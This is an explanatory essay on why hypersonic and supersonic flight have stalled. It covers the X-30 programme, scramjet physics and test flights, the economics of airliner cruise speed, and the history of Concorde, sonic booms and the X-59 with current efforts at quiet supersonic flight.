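Congress appropriated almost $1.7 billion for the National Aero-Space Plane between 1986 and 1993. NASA's staff and facilities and the companies' own spending added roughly $1.2 billion. For 1993 the administration requested $255 million and Congress provided $150 million, with nothing for NASA's share. GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* (1993) found that the officials in charge had still not given clear direction on what to do next. The encyclopedia article *Rockwell X-30* gives 1993 as the year the project was cancelled, before anyone had built a prototype.

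### Heat

In *Facing the Heat Barrier*, the historian Heppenheimer defines hypersonics as the study of flight at speeds where aerodynamic heating dominates the physics. The formula used earlier to explain why Mach 3 aircraft needed titanium or steel, T(1 + 0.2M²), gives the *stagnation temperature*. The table adds the X-15's top speed, again for an outside temperature of −57°C, and its last column corrects for the way real air absorbs heat.

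| Mach number | Ideal formula (°C) | Real air (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 117 | 117 |
| 3 | 334 | 328 |
| 6.7 | 1,889 | about 1,660 |

The formula assumes that warming air by one degree always takes the same amount of energy. In hot air, some of the energy makes the molecules vibrate, so the real temperature is lower than the formula gives. The difference is small at Mach 3 but more than 200 degrees at Mach 6.7. At higher speeds the molecules break apart, which absorbs even more energy. At Mach 25 the formula gives about 27,000°C, several times the real temperature.

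An aircraft's skin stays cooler than the hottest air because it radiates heat away. The X-15 also flew at top speed so briefly that its nickel-alloy skin, which could tolerate about 650°C, had little time to heat through. An airliner would have to withstand the heat for most of an hour on every flight, for years. The X-30's designers planned to cool its hottest parts by pumping hydrogen fuel through them.

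### How a scramjet works

A ramjet uses the aircraft's speed to compress air, so it needs no spinning blades. Air slows down in the inlet and its pressure rises, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas leaves through a nozzle faster than the air came in. In the ideal case, the inlet at Mach M multiplies the pressure by (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5. This factor is 37 at Mach 3, about what the compressor in an airliner's engine achieves, but only 1.2 at Mach 0.5. At rest there is no compression, so a ramjet cannot take off by itself.

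Beyond about Mach 5, a ramjet works poorly because slowing the incoming air to below the speed of sound makes it too hot for fuel to burn efficiently, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A *scramjet*, short for supersonic combustion ramjet, slows the air less, keeping it supersonic while the fuel burns. The fuel has about a thousandth of a second to mix, ignite and burn. A scramjet must be moving even faster than a ramjet before it works, so a rocket or another engine has to accelerate it first.

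Thrust also becomes harder to produce as speed rises. Burning hydrogen with the oxygen in a kilogram of air releases about 3.5 megajoules. At Mach 3, that is nine times the air's kinetic energy relative to the aircraft. At Mach 16, where the X-30 was due to start using rockets as well, it is only about 30%. Even a perfect engine would then expel the air just 14% faster than it came in, and small losses in the inlet or nozzle could cancel the thrust.

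Hydrogen suits such an engine because it burns quickly and can absorb a lot of heat on its way to the engine. It also holds nearly three times as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel. But liquid hydrogen is so much less dense that the same energy takes up about four times the space. The aircraft therefore needs a fat body, which adds structure, drag and surface to protect from heat. The X-30's designers chose slush hydrogen, a denser mixture of liquid and frozen hydrogen, to make the tanks somewhat smaller.

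Engineers could not fully test the X-30's engine on the ground. GAO pointed out in 1992 that American facilities could not fully reproduce scramjet conditions for sustained periods above Mach 8, even for a small engine, and that the United States had never flown a scramjet. The X-30 was supposed to use scramjets up to Mach 16, so engineers would have had to build a very expensive aircraft to find out whether its engine worked.

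### Seconds, then minutes

NASA next tried a much smaller craft, the X-43A, which was uncrewed and less than four metres long. A rocket carried it to its test speed. It made two successful flights in 2004, running its scramjet for about ten seconds each time, and reached Mach 9.6 on the second, in November. Eurasia Review's *Chasing The Firestorm* reasonably counts this as proof that such an engine could work in flight, but the X-43A carried no payload and fell into the sea afterwards.

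The Air Force's X-51A gave up some speed for endurance. SpaceNews explained before the first flight that it used jet fuel, which takes up far less space than hydrogen, and had an actively cooled engine that could run for minutes. Two of its four flights failed. On its best flight, in May 2013, the X-51A reached Mach 5.1 and its scramjet ran for about three and a half minutes, long enough to cover some 300 km.

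A few minutes of flight can be enough for a missile, which carries no passengers, needs no runway and flies only once. In 2010 the historian Richard Hallion told a seminar that a hypersonic missile could be operational within ten years if the Air Force chose to pursue it, Air Force Magazine reported. Two experimental American scramjet missiles later flew successfully, one from Raytheon in 2021 and one from Lockheed Martin by 2023. In 2026 the Air Force had only just begun flight tests of its scramjet missile, HACM. Aaj Tak's *अमेरिका ने ऑस्ट्रेलिया में किया HACM हाइपरसोनिक क्रूज मिसाइल का परीक्षण*, a report in Hindi, says that the first test took place in Australia, about two years late, and that the Air Force had cut the planned tests from seven to five. It was not clear whether the missile flew under its own power after release.

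### What start-ups have flown

The American company Stratolaunch has come closest to bringing back the X-15, in an uncrewed form. Its Talon-A drops from a carrier aircraft, accelerates with a rocket engine and lands on a runway. Aerospace Testing International dates the Talon-A's first hypersonic flight to December 2024 and calls that flight the first by a reusable American aircraft of this kind since 1968, which is true only if one excludes the Space Shuttle. In July 2026 Stratolaunch (2026) claimed more than ten successful hypersonic flights, but did not give their speeds or durations. Its customers include the Missile Defense Agency, for which Stratolaunch (2026) separately reported flying a mission on 6 March.

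Hermeus, founded in 2018, has the harder goal of taking off from a runway and reaching hypersonic speed with air-breathing engines. Its uncrewed Quarterhorse Mk 2.1 reached Mach 1.21 in May 2026, according to Airforce Technology (2026). iXBT's *1497 км/ч за три полёта*, a second-hand account in Russian, gives Mach 1.6 for the next flight, which is still slower than the F-104 fighter of 1958.

Hermeus's faster aircraft are still plans. Trevithick (2026), in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman*, reported in November that the company hoped to pass Mach 2 with its next version. A later version, the Mk 3, is meant to exceed Mach 5, according to FlightGlobal. Hermeus has switched from a turbojet to a ramjet in a ground facility that simulated Mach 4, as the Notre Dame Turbomachinery Lab's *Media Mentions* (2023) describes, but it has not yet done so in flight.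 Its flights so far have also hardly tested its ability to handle heat, since the stagnation temperature is about 54°C at Mach 1.6 and close to 1,000°C at Mach 5.

Hermeus has also proposed Halcyon, a Mach 5 passenger aircraft (Air Data News), but the company's current business is military. Hermeus' *Newsroom* lists a $219 million Pentagon contract, and the partnership with Northrop Grumman is for uncrewed military aircraft. In September 2026 the company unveiled Ramjet-X, a small ramjet vehicle that Quarterhorse would release in mid-air. Axios' *Hermeus unveils Ramjet-X, a "high-Mach" aircraft* (2026) describes it as a test service for the defence sector.

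Rocket travel between cities would avoid the problem of hypersonic cruise by leaving the atmosphere. In 2017 Elon Musk proposed using SpaceX's planned Starship to carry passengers between most distant cities in about half an hour. No company has yet offered such a service. An intercontinental trip requires nearly orbital speed and ends with a hot re-entry. Noise would probably force the launch sites offshore, so passengers would spend more time on boats than in flight. Safety is an even bigger obstacle. Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights killed their crews, whereas airlines have less than one fatal accident per million flights.

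### Why the idea keeps returning

Hallion, a former chief historian of the Air Force, reviewed the record from Dyna-Soar to the National Aerospace Plane in his 2010 paper *Hypersonic Power Projection*. He attributed the poor results to a lack of focus and to problems specific to each programme. By 2000, doubts had grown enough that the Air Force commissioned a study of whether hypersonics was worth funding at all. The study concluded that hypersonics was worth funding.

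The X-30 supports part of this explanation, because officials changed it from a research aircraft to an operational one and back again. But better management could not have changed hydrogen's low density or the energy it releases when burned. Steadier funding might have produced the X-43A's results a decade earlier and still left engineers far from an aircraft that could reach orbit.

The idea of hypersonic flight survived past failures partly because advocates could point to some technical success in each programme, and partly because the proposed purpose kept changing. Advocates wanted hypersonic craft for bombing in the 1950s, for airliners in the 1960s, for cheap access to space in the 1980s and for missiles after 2000. In 1992 GAO noted that officials were defending the X-30 by citing savings from later operational aircraft, although these would need their own development programmes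 and could not enter service until well into the twenty-first century. Because the promised benefits depended on later aircraft, a disappointing result did little to disprove them.

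## Why do airliners fly no faster than the Boeing 707?

The Boeing 707-320B of the 1960s cruised at Mach 0.83 to keep costs down, though it could cruise at up to Mach 0.87. The Boeing 787 cruises at Mach 0.85. In the table, the figures for the first four aircraft come from NASA's *Quest for Performance*, a history of aircraft design, and the rest are commonly published figures.

| Airliner | Entered service | Cruise Mach number |
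|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet 1 | 1952 | 0.74 |
| Boeing 707-320B | 1962 | 0.83 economical, 0.87 maximum |
| Douglas DC-8 | 1959 | About the same as the 707 |
| Convair 990 | 1962 | 0.89 maximum |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | About 0.85 |
| Boeing 777 | 1995 | 0.84 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 0.85 |
| Airbus A350 | 2015 | 0.85 |

The Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, which make most of the world's short flights, cruise at about Mach 0.78, slower than the 707. The 707 could fly faster than airlines flew it. Aviation Week (1958) reported reaching Mach 0.92 in a trial flight.

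### Journey times

In April 1953 the Comet, the first jet airliner, began flying from London to Tokyo. The trip took 36 hours, compared with 85 in a propeller aircraft. A nonstop flight took less than 12 hours until 2022, and now takes about 14 because many airlines avoid Russian airspace. Today's airliners cruise only about 15% faster than the Comet, so most of the time saved since then came from longer range. The Comet could fly only 1,750 miles (2,800 km) with a full load, so it had to stop repeatedly for fuel, on a route about 70% longer than the direct one. It cruised at 490 mph but averaged 283 mph over the whole journey.

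Trips have often become longer on routes that the first jets could already fly nonstop. In the 1960s, airlines scheduled roughly five to five and a half hours for a flight from New York to Los Angeles, and today they schedule a little over six. Part of the difference is slower flight, as many aircraft on this route are now Airbus A321s, which cruise at about Mach 0.78. Without wind, an A321 takes about 37 minutes longer to fly the 2,475 miles than a 707 at its maximum cruising speed. Aircraft also spend longer queuing at busy airports, and airlines add extra time to their timetables so that fewer flights count as late.

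### Drag near the speed of sound

Air speeds up as it flows over the top of a wing. When an aircraft flies at Mach 0.8, some of this air may already be moving faster than sound. It slows down through a shock wave, a thin layer in which the pressure jumps, and this wastes energy as heat. The shock can also make the air behind it break away from the wing. Engineers call the extra resistance *wave drag*. It is close to zero up to a certain Mach number, which depends on the wing, and then rises steeply.

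Sweeping the wings back delays this rise because a wing responds mainly to the part of the airflow that meets its leading edge at a right angle. The 707's wings are swept by 35 degrees, so at Mach 0.85 that part is 0.85 × cos 35°, or about Mach 0.70. Real wings gain less than this calculation suggests. Swept wings are also heavier than straight ones of the same span and need more complex flaps for landing.

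In the 1960s Richard Whitcomb of NASA developed the *supercritical wing*, which has a flatter top, so the air over it speeds up less and the shock is weaker. Designers could have used this to fly faster with a wing of the same thickness, but they mostly used it to make the wing thicker, and therefore lighter or longer, at the same speed. Whitcomb had also found that narrowing the fuselage where the wings join it reduces wave drag. This technique, called area ruling, makes the fuselage heavier and more expensive.

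In the NASA study *Sensitivity of Transport Aircraft Performance and Economics to Advanced Technology*, Ardema (1974) used a computer program to design ten airliners for speeds from Mach 0.70 to Mach 0.98. Each had 200 seats, a range of 5,000 km and supercritical wings. The table shows four of them, with the yearly return on investment at three fuel prices in 1974 money.

| Cruise Mach | Design | Lift-to-drag ratio | Fuel per seat-mile | Return, fuel at 16¢ a gallon | Return, 32.5¢ | Return, 65¢ |
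|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Straight wing | 18.2 | 100 | 23.5% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.85 | Swept wing | 17.2 | 112 | 23.4% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| 0.90 | Swept wing | 16.0 | 122 | 23.9% | 19.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.98 | Swept wing, narrowed body | 15.4 | 132 | 21.8% | 17.8% | 9.8% |

The fastest aircraft in Ardema's study flew 22% faster than the slowest and burned 32% more fuel. That fuel figure is optimistic, because Ardema assumed that good design would eliminate wave drag. Mach 0.90 gave the best return when fuel cost less than about 25 cents a gallon, or roughly $1.70 in today's money, and Mach 0.80 did when fuel cost more. By 1981 American airlines were paying about a dollar a gallon, equivalent to 54 cents in 1974, which was close to Ardema's extreme case. Fuel fell below the threshold again in the 1990s, but airliners still didn't speed up. The faster aircraft's return would have been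 higher by less than half a percentage point.

### Range and fuel

The Breguet range equation gives the distance R that an aircraft can cruise on a given amount of fuel:

R = η × (L/D) × (h/g) × ln(W₁/W₂).

η is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work, L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, h is the energy in a kilogram of fuel, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. For jet fuel, h/g is about 4,400 km. The fuel needed to carry a tonne of aircraft one kilometre is inversely proportional to η × L/D.

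NASA derives a formula for the efficiency of a jet engine, η = 24.3M/c per cent, where M is the Mach number and c is the fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. At the same thrust, an engine does more useful work at a higher speed. Jets therefore suit fast aircraft, and flying very slowly doesn't save them fuel. Among Ardema's designs, the one for Mach 0.70 burned slightly more fuel than those for Mach 0.75 and 0.80.

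The table applies the formula to three aircraft. The 707's lift-to-drag ratio is at the lower end of NASA's estimate, and the other inputs are approximate published values.

| | Boeing 707-320B | Boeing 787 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise Mach number | 0.83 | 0.85 | 2.02 |
| Fuel per hour per unit of thrust (c) | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| Engine efficiency (η) | 25% | 40% | 41% |
| Lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) | 19 | 20 | 7.2 |
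| η × L/D | 4.8 | 7.9 | 2.9 |

Concorde's engines were about as efficient in cruise as the 787's, because Concorde flew more than twice as fast. But it had much more drag for its weight, so it burned about 2.7 times as much fuel per kilometre for each tonne of aircraft. If both used 40% of their starting weight as fuel, the range equation would give the 787 a range of 17,800 km and Concorde 6,600 km, ignoring climb and reserves. Concorde also weighed about 1.85 tonnes per seat at take-off, roughly twice as much as a 787, so it burned nearly six times as much fuel per seat over the same distance.

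Most of the improvement in airliners since the 707 has come from their engines. For the same thrust, speeding up a lot of air slightly takes less energy than speeding up a little air greatly. If the exhaust leaves at twice the aircraft's speed, at most two-thirds of the energy added to the air helps to propel the aircraft. At one and a half times the aircraft's speed, the limit rises to 80%. Modern engines therefore have very large fans that send most of the air around the core. But a large fan needs a wide casing, which adds drag at high speed. In Ardema's designs, the best ratio of air around the core to air through it fell from 5.8 at Mach 0.70 to 3.2 at Mach 0.90. The technology that was improving fastest was therefore better suited to moderate speeds.

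### The price of speed across all transport

In 1950 the engineers Giuseppe Gabrielli and Theodore von Kármán compared how much power ships, trains, cars and aircraft need for their speed. For each vehicle, they divided the installed power P by the weight W times the top speed V. This ratio, P/(WV), has no units and works like a coefficient of friction, so a lower number means the vehicle needs less force to move its weight. They plotted the ratio against speed on logarithmic scales.

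Ingenia's *What Price Speed* (2005) reproduces and updates the diagram. Broadly, ships had values between 0.001 and 0.01, land vehicles between 0.01 and 0.1, and aircraft above 0.1. Nearly all the vehicles lay above a straight line with a slope of one, which Gabrielli and von Kármán took as the best performance possible at the time. Along this line, doubling the speed doubles the energy needed to move a tonne one kilometre and quadruples the power. Some trains did better than this line because the front of a train meets most of the air resistance, so extra carriages add little.

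By 2004 the best ships, land vehicles and aircraft had all moved below the old line. Ingenia's example for aircraft is the Boeing 747-400ER, which uses about 78 megawatts in cruise. At its maximum take-off weight of 413 tonnes and a speed of 1,020 km/h, P/(WV) is about 0.07. Concorde was well above the line. But an aircraft's position depends on which power is counted, and Concorde's drag in cruise was about 14% of its weight, while its engines' full thrust with afterburners was more than a third of it. The diagram also makes Concorde look more efficient at carrying passengers than it was, because it uses the weight of the whole aircraft, and passengers made up very little of that.

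The diagram doesn't show which speed is best. A supertanker is far below an airliner on it, but few people would cross the Atlantic in one to save energy. Gabrielli and von Kármán saw the choice of speed as a balance between the cost of transport and the value of the time people or goods spend in transit.

### What an hour is worth to an airline

A faster flight costs an airline more in fuel but less in crew wages, and the aircraft can make more trips in a year. This trade-off had strongly favored jets. The 707 was about two-thirds faster than the propeller-driven Constellation, so it could have done the work of more than one Constellation even with the same number of seats, and it had more. Going from Mach 0.85 to Mach 0.98 would add only 15% to an airliner's speed.

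By a rough estimate from Ardema's figures, passengers would have had to pay about $9.50 for each hour saved by flying at Mach 0.98 instead of Mach 0.80, at a time when the average American worker earned a little over $4 an hour. At the middle fuel price, the faster aircraft cost 0.165 cents more per seat to operate for each mile flown, or $5.13 over the full range of about 3,100 miles. Ardema assumed that half the seats would be empty, so each passenger would have to pay about $10 to save some 65 minutes. At the highest fuel price, each hour saved would cost about $18.50. Fuller aircraft would reduce these amounts, but the estimate already includes the extra trips the faster aircraft could make.

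Ardema probably gave faster aircraft too much credit for their speed. He assumed that flying hours per year stay constant as speed rises, so a 22% faster aircraft made nearly 22% more trips, and he conceded that this assumption might not be strictly valid. An aircraft that lands an hour earlier can't always leave an hour earlier, because passengers want to depart at certain times and some airports close at night.

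Some people will pay for a small gain in speed if they can buy it separately. According to NASA, the Gulfstream II business jet of 1966 had a maximum cruising speed of Mach 0.85. Bombardier's current Global 8000 has a top speed of Mach 0.95. But an airliner's passengers all travel at the same speed, including those who chose the flight because it was the cheapest.

There is also a limit to how slowly airlines will fly to save fuel. When Boeing considered making an airliner like the C-5A military freighter in the 1960s, the freighter's planned cruising speed of 506 mph was too slow, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*.

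### Two attempts at a faster airliner

The Convair 990 was the fastest subsonic airliner of its time. Large pods on the back edges of its wings, based on Whitcomb's work, weakened the shock waves and held extra fuel. AirlineRatings' *The Need For Speed (Or Not)* reports that it burned a lot of fuel and had 96 to 121 seats, compared with about 150 on a 707 or DC-8. Convair built only 37, while Boeing sold more than 900 commercial 707s. *The Jetmakers*, a history of jet manufacturers, counts the enormous loss that Convair's parent company made on the 990 and its predecessor, the 880, among the industry's worst failures.

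This is weaker evidence against speed than it looks, because the 990 had other faults. It arrived later than its rivals, carried fewer people and lacked true intercontinental range. But the pursuit of speed caused some of these faults, since a slimmer body has less drag but fewer seats.

Boeing's Sonic Cruiser, a long-range airliner proposed in 2001 to fly at up to Mach 0.98, was a better test. Air & Space's *Moments and Milestones* reported that it would save at least two hours across the Atlantic and three across the Pacific. Speed alone could not have saved that much time. Flying from London to New York at Mach 0.98 instead of Mach 0.85 saves about 50 minutes, and a flight would have to be more than 13,000 km long to save two hours. The reported savings make sense only if passengers would also have avoided a stop or a change of aircraft, which a slower long-range airliner could offer too.

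Boeing planned to deliver the first Sonic Cruiser in 2008, according to *The Sonic Cruiser*, a Stanford case study. Air travel fell sharply after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and airlines lost $13 billion that year and $11.3 billion in 2002. Boeing then offered airlines a choice between the Sonic Cruiser and an aircraft of normal speed that used the same technology to cut operating costs by 15–20%, FlightGlobal reported. They chose the one that was cheaper to operate. Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002 and developed the other design into the 787.

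The slower aircraft's promised fuel saving may be overstated. CNN Money (2002) put it at up to 20%, and fuel was then only about an eighth of airlines' costs. Much of the Sonic Cruiser research carried over to the slower aircraft, and Boeing used composites to make it lighter. The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* (2002) explains that nearly all of the nine suppliers Boeing had chosen for the Sonic Cruiser were experts in lightweight composites.

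Boeing's Alan Mulally blamed the economic downturn and terrorism, and FlightGlobal thought the attacks had clearly influenced the decision. They may have determined its timing. But air travel recovered and airlines made record profits in the 2010s, and still no manufacturer launched a similar aircraft. Airlines have ordered more than 2,000 Boeing 787s.

### What improved instead

Air travel improved in most other ways while speed stayed the same. The table's fuel comparison is calculated from the Breguet figures above. The 707's range does not account for the reserve fuel a real flight must carry, whereas the Singapore–New York route is an actual service, the longest in the world in 2004.

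| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per tonne of aircraft per km | Boeing 707-320B: 100 | Boeing 787: about 60 |
| Range | Comet 1: 2,800 km; 707-320B: 10,000 km, both fully loaded | Singapore–New York: 15,323 km |
| US domestic fare per mile, after inflation | 1978: 100 | 2019: about 50 |
| Passengers' risk of death per flight | 1968–77: about 1 in 350,000 | 2018–22: about 1 in 13.7 million |

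American fares fell partly because of better technology, but also because the government stopped regulating them in 1978 and because airlines filled more of their seats and fitted them closer together. Flying became safer because of better training and air traffic control as well as better aircraft.

A forecaster in 1965 could have plotted all four measures, since manufacturers published ranges and American airlines had to report their traffic, revenue, fuel use and accidents to the government. Range, fares and safety were already improving. The trend in fuel use would have misled the forecaster, because the first jets burned considerably more per seat than the last large propeller airliners. Extending that trend would have predicted further increases, but fuel use per seat was about to start falling and would keep improving for decades.

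Forecasters could also combine size and speed. In *Transportation and Energy Systems in the U.S.*, Nakicenovic (1987) plotted how many passenger-kilometres an airliner could produce in an hour. The DC-3 of 1935 could produce about 7,400, with 21 passengers at 350 km/h, and the Boeing 747 about 500,000, with 500 passengers at around 1,000 km/h. Passenger capacity grew by a factor of 24 and speed by a factor of less than three. The curve kept rising after speeds levelled off because airliners could still get larger.

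He fitted an S-curve with a ceiling equivalent to about 1,200 passengers at subsonic speed. He suggested that supersonic airliners with 300 to 400 seats, or hypersonic ones with 200 to 250, might be a better choice for the early 2000s, but neither appeared. The largest airliner since then, the Airbus A380, usually had about 500 seats, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021 because most airlines preferred smaller aircraft. Nakicenovic's curve for jet engines, by contrast, was too low. It levelled off at 29,000 kg of thrust, but less than twenty years later an engine for the Boeing 777 produced over 50,000 kg.

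By the early 1970s, people assessing aviation's needs no longer put speed first. A 1971 US government study gave priority to noise, congestion and short-haul services, as DoD-NASA-DOT recorded in 1972. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a 1980 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, forecast that the next long-range subsonic airliners would carry 200 to 400 people up to 12,000 km at Mach 0.85. The 787 and the A350 fit this description well, except that their range is somewhat longer.

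## Why did supersonic airliners fail, and what has changed in the 2020s?

Governments paid to develop all the first supersonic airliners. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and the Soviet Union soon began work on the Tupolev Tu-144. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to a bigger and faster aircraft, which became the Boeing 2707. Western airlines reserved dozens of these planes before anyone knew what they would cost to run.

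| | Concorde | Tu-144 | Boeing 2707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | Mach 2.0 | About Mach 2 | Mach 2.7 (planned) |
| Seats | About 100 | Up to 140 | 250–300 (planned) |
| Options or reservations at the peak | More than 70 | None outside the Soviet Union | 122 |
| Aircraft built | 20, of which 14 entered airline service | 16 | 0 |
| Passenger service | 1976–2003 | 1977–78 | None |

### The first generation

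The first official estimate of Concorde's development cost was £150–170 million. Britain and France eventually spent more than £1 billion, and inflation explains only part of the increase. Britain's new government wanted to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause and ministers feared France would sue.

Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought Concorde. They bought nine, and the governments later sold them the other five for token sums. A return fare between London and New York was about $8,000 in 1997, or about $16,000 in today's money. From 1984 British Airways paid Concorde's support costs itself and reportedly made an operating profit, but it never had to repay the development costs. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003. By then British Airways had carried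 about 2.5 million people on Concorde in 27 years, roughly a fifth of the number that all airlines now carry in a day.

The Tu-144 was the first passenger jet to fly faster than sound, in June 1969, although National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) calls Concorde the only one to have done so. The Tu-144 was a worse airliner than Concorde. It needed afterburners to stay at Mach 2, which used so much fuel that its range was short, and its cabin was extremely noisy. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. Aeroflot began carrying passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977 and stopped the following June, after 55 flights and another crash.

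Boeing never completed a prototype of the 2707. At Mach 2.7, air brought to rest against the aircraft reaches about 258°C, compared with 117°C at Mach 2, so Boeing had to use titanium instead of aluminium. The company won the contract with a wing that swung back for supersonic flight, found that the pivots made the aircraft too heavy, and started again with a fixed wing in 1968. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, by 217 votes to 203 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate, after the government had spent about $1 billion.

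In the late 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast that airlines would buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, even if the planes had to stay subsonic over land. The number of air passengers worldwide more than tripled between 1970 and 1990, but nearly all of them flew on subsonic jets. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, had about four times as many seats as Concorde. The price of oil then quadrupled in 1973–74, which made Concorde's heavy fuel use much more expensive.

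### How a sonic boom forms

An aircraft pushes air aside, and the resulting pressure waves travel at the speed of sound. Below Mach 1 they run ahead of the aircraft. Above Mach 1 the aircraft outruns them, and they pile up along a cone with its tip at the nose. While the aircraft moves a distance Vt, the sound spreads only ct, so the angle μ between the cone and the flight path is given by

sin μ = c/V = 1/M.

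At Mach 2 the angle is 30 degrees. If the aircraft is 18 km up, the cone touches the ground about 31 km behind it, so people directly below hear the boom nearly a minute after the aircraft passes over. The cone follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so everyone along the way hears a boom, not just people near the place where it passed Mach 1.

The nose, wings, engine inlets and tail each produce a shock wave. Stronger shocks travel slightly faster than weaker ones, so the shocks merge on the way down into two, one at the front and one at the back. On the ground, the pressure jumps, falls below normal and jumps back, which people often hear as a double bang. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* puts Concorde's pressure jump at 0.014 pounds per square inch (about 2 pounds per square foot). This is only 0.1% of atmospheric pressure,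 but about fifteen times the pulse of bass felt near the speakers at a concert.

Flying a little slower hardly helps. In the theory that the mathematician Gerald Whitham published in 1952, the part of the jump caused by the aircraft's volume is proportional to

(M² − 1)^(1/8) / h^(3/4),

where h is the height, if the atmosphere is uniform. Slowing from Mach 2 to Mach 1.4 reduces this by only 13%. Doubling the height reduces it by about 40%, but an aircraft needs larger wings to fly in thinner air.

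### Oklahoma City and the 1973 ban

In February 1964 the FAA began testing sonic booms over Oklahoma City, eight a day starting at seven in the morning, to see whether people would get used to them. Air Force aircraft made 1,253 booms over six months. Popular Science reports that the agency received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage such as broken windows and cracked walls. The city council asked for the flights to stop.

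Researchers from the University of Chicago interviewed residents during the trial.

| Response | Early in the trial | End of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Could live with eight booms a day indefinitely | 91% | 73% |
| More than a little annoyed | 37% | 56% |

The FAA presented the 73% acceptance rate as good news, but acceptance had fallen by 18 percentage points in half a year, and almost four in ten residents believed that the booms had damaged their homes. The planners had also made the booms stronger during the trial, so it is impossible to tell from the survey whether residents were growing tired of the booms or reacting to the louder ones. Residents of Oklahoma City were probably more accepting than people elsewhere would have been, since the FAA and the Air Force were major employers there. The flights also took place only in the daytime.

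William Shurcliff, a physicist who founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, estimated that each flight's boom would be heard across a strip 40 to 60 miles wide. At the population density of the time, a 50-mile-wide strip from New York to Los Angeles would have held roughly eight million people. If 27% of them had found regular flights intolerable, as in Oklahoma City, that would have been about two million people.

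In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1 over American land, regardless of how much noise they made. When the American airline Braniff leased Concordes for flights between Washington and Dallas in 1979, it had to fly them at about Mach 0.95. Braniff ended the flights the next year, having filled fewer than half the seats.

The ban is a reasonable explanation for the lack of supersonic routes within America, but a weaker one for the failure of the whole first generation of supersonic airliners. Congress had cancelled the 2707 two years before the ban took effect, and Pan Am and TWA had given up their Concorde options a few months before it, in January 1973. Airlines had seen a ban coming, because the FAA had proposed one in 1970. But Concorde could still fly supersonically over the Atlantic, between some of the richest cities in the world, and no airline outside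 Britain and France bought one even for those routes.

### NASA's X-59 and the shaped boom

Designers can keep the shocks from merging by controlling where on the aircraft they form. NASA's X-59, built by Lockheed Martin, is about 30 metres long with a single seat, and its thin nose takes up nearly a third of that length. The engine sits on top so that its inlet sends shocks upwards. A normal canopy would create a strong shock, so the pilot has no forward window and sees ahead through cameras. If the design works, the pressure on the ground will rise gradually and people will hear a soft thump. NASA is aiming for 75 perceived decibels, which would sound roughly an eighth to a tenth as loud as Concorde's boom at about 105.

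The X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026). A week later it reached its target of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Cameron, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*, 2026). By late October it had flown 40 times since its first flight and reached Mach 1.53 (AVweb, *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida*). The aircraft has handled much as the computer models predicted, without instability or excessive vibration.

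NASA has not yet shown that the X-59 is quiet. A chase plane accompanied it on its test flights, and dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* explains that the chase plane's booms drowned out any sound from the X-59. NASA took ownership of the aircraft in November 2026, and GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026) notes that the sound tests are still to come. NASA will first measure the thump with instruments on the ground and in the air, then fly over selected communities and ask residents what they heard.

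A good result from the X-59 would still leave the problem of size. The X-59 weighs less than 15 tonnes at take-off, while Concorde weighed 185. A heavier aircraft has to push down harder on the air to stay up, which strengthens the shocks. An airliner also couldn't seat passengers in a long, thin nose like the X-59's.

### Mach cutoff

The other approach is to keep the boom from reaching the ground. Because sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, the lower part of a descending shock wave moves ahead of the upper part, and the wave gradually bends upwards. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air this happens as long as the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, so the highest possible Mach number is

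M = c(ground)/c(cruise) = 1,225/1,060 ≈ 1.15.

Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, tested the method with a small piloted aircraft called XB-1. It broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* reports that a few weeks later it flew supersonic without anyone on the ground hearing a boom. XB-1 never went faster than about Mach 1.2. TecnoAndroid's *Boom Supersonic, United dubita del debutto di Overture nel 2029* says the method needs particular atmospheric conditions.

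Wind matters because the limit applies to speed over the ground. An aircraft flying into a 100 km/h headwind can reach about Mach 1.25, but it still crosses the ground at 1,225 km/h. With a tailwind of more than about 160 km/h, common in the winter jet stream, it can't exceed Mach 1 without sending a boom to the ground. Cold weather on the ground also lowers the limit, and high terrain leaves less room for the wave to turn.

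At best, Mach cutoff lets an airliner fly about 36% faster than today's 900 km/h. If it held that speed all the way from New York to Los Angeles in still air, it would save about 70 minutes. A shaped aircraft at Mach 1.4 would save nearly 105 minutes, if people below accepted the thump.

### The new rules

In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December of that year. The agency missed the deadline, and at the end of June 2026 it announced only a proposal to repeal the ban (Revell 2026, *'Lightning speed'*). It published the proposal on 2 July.

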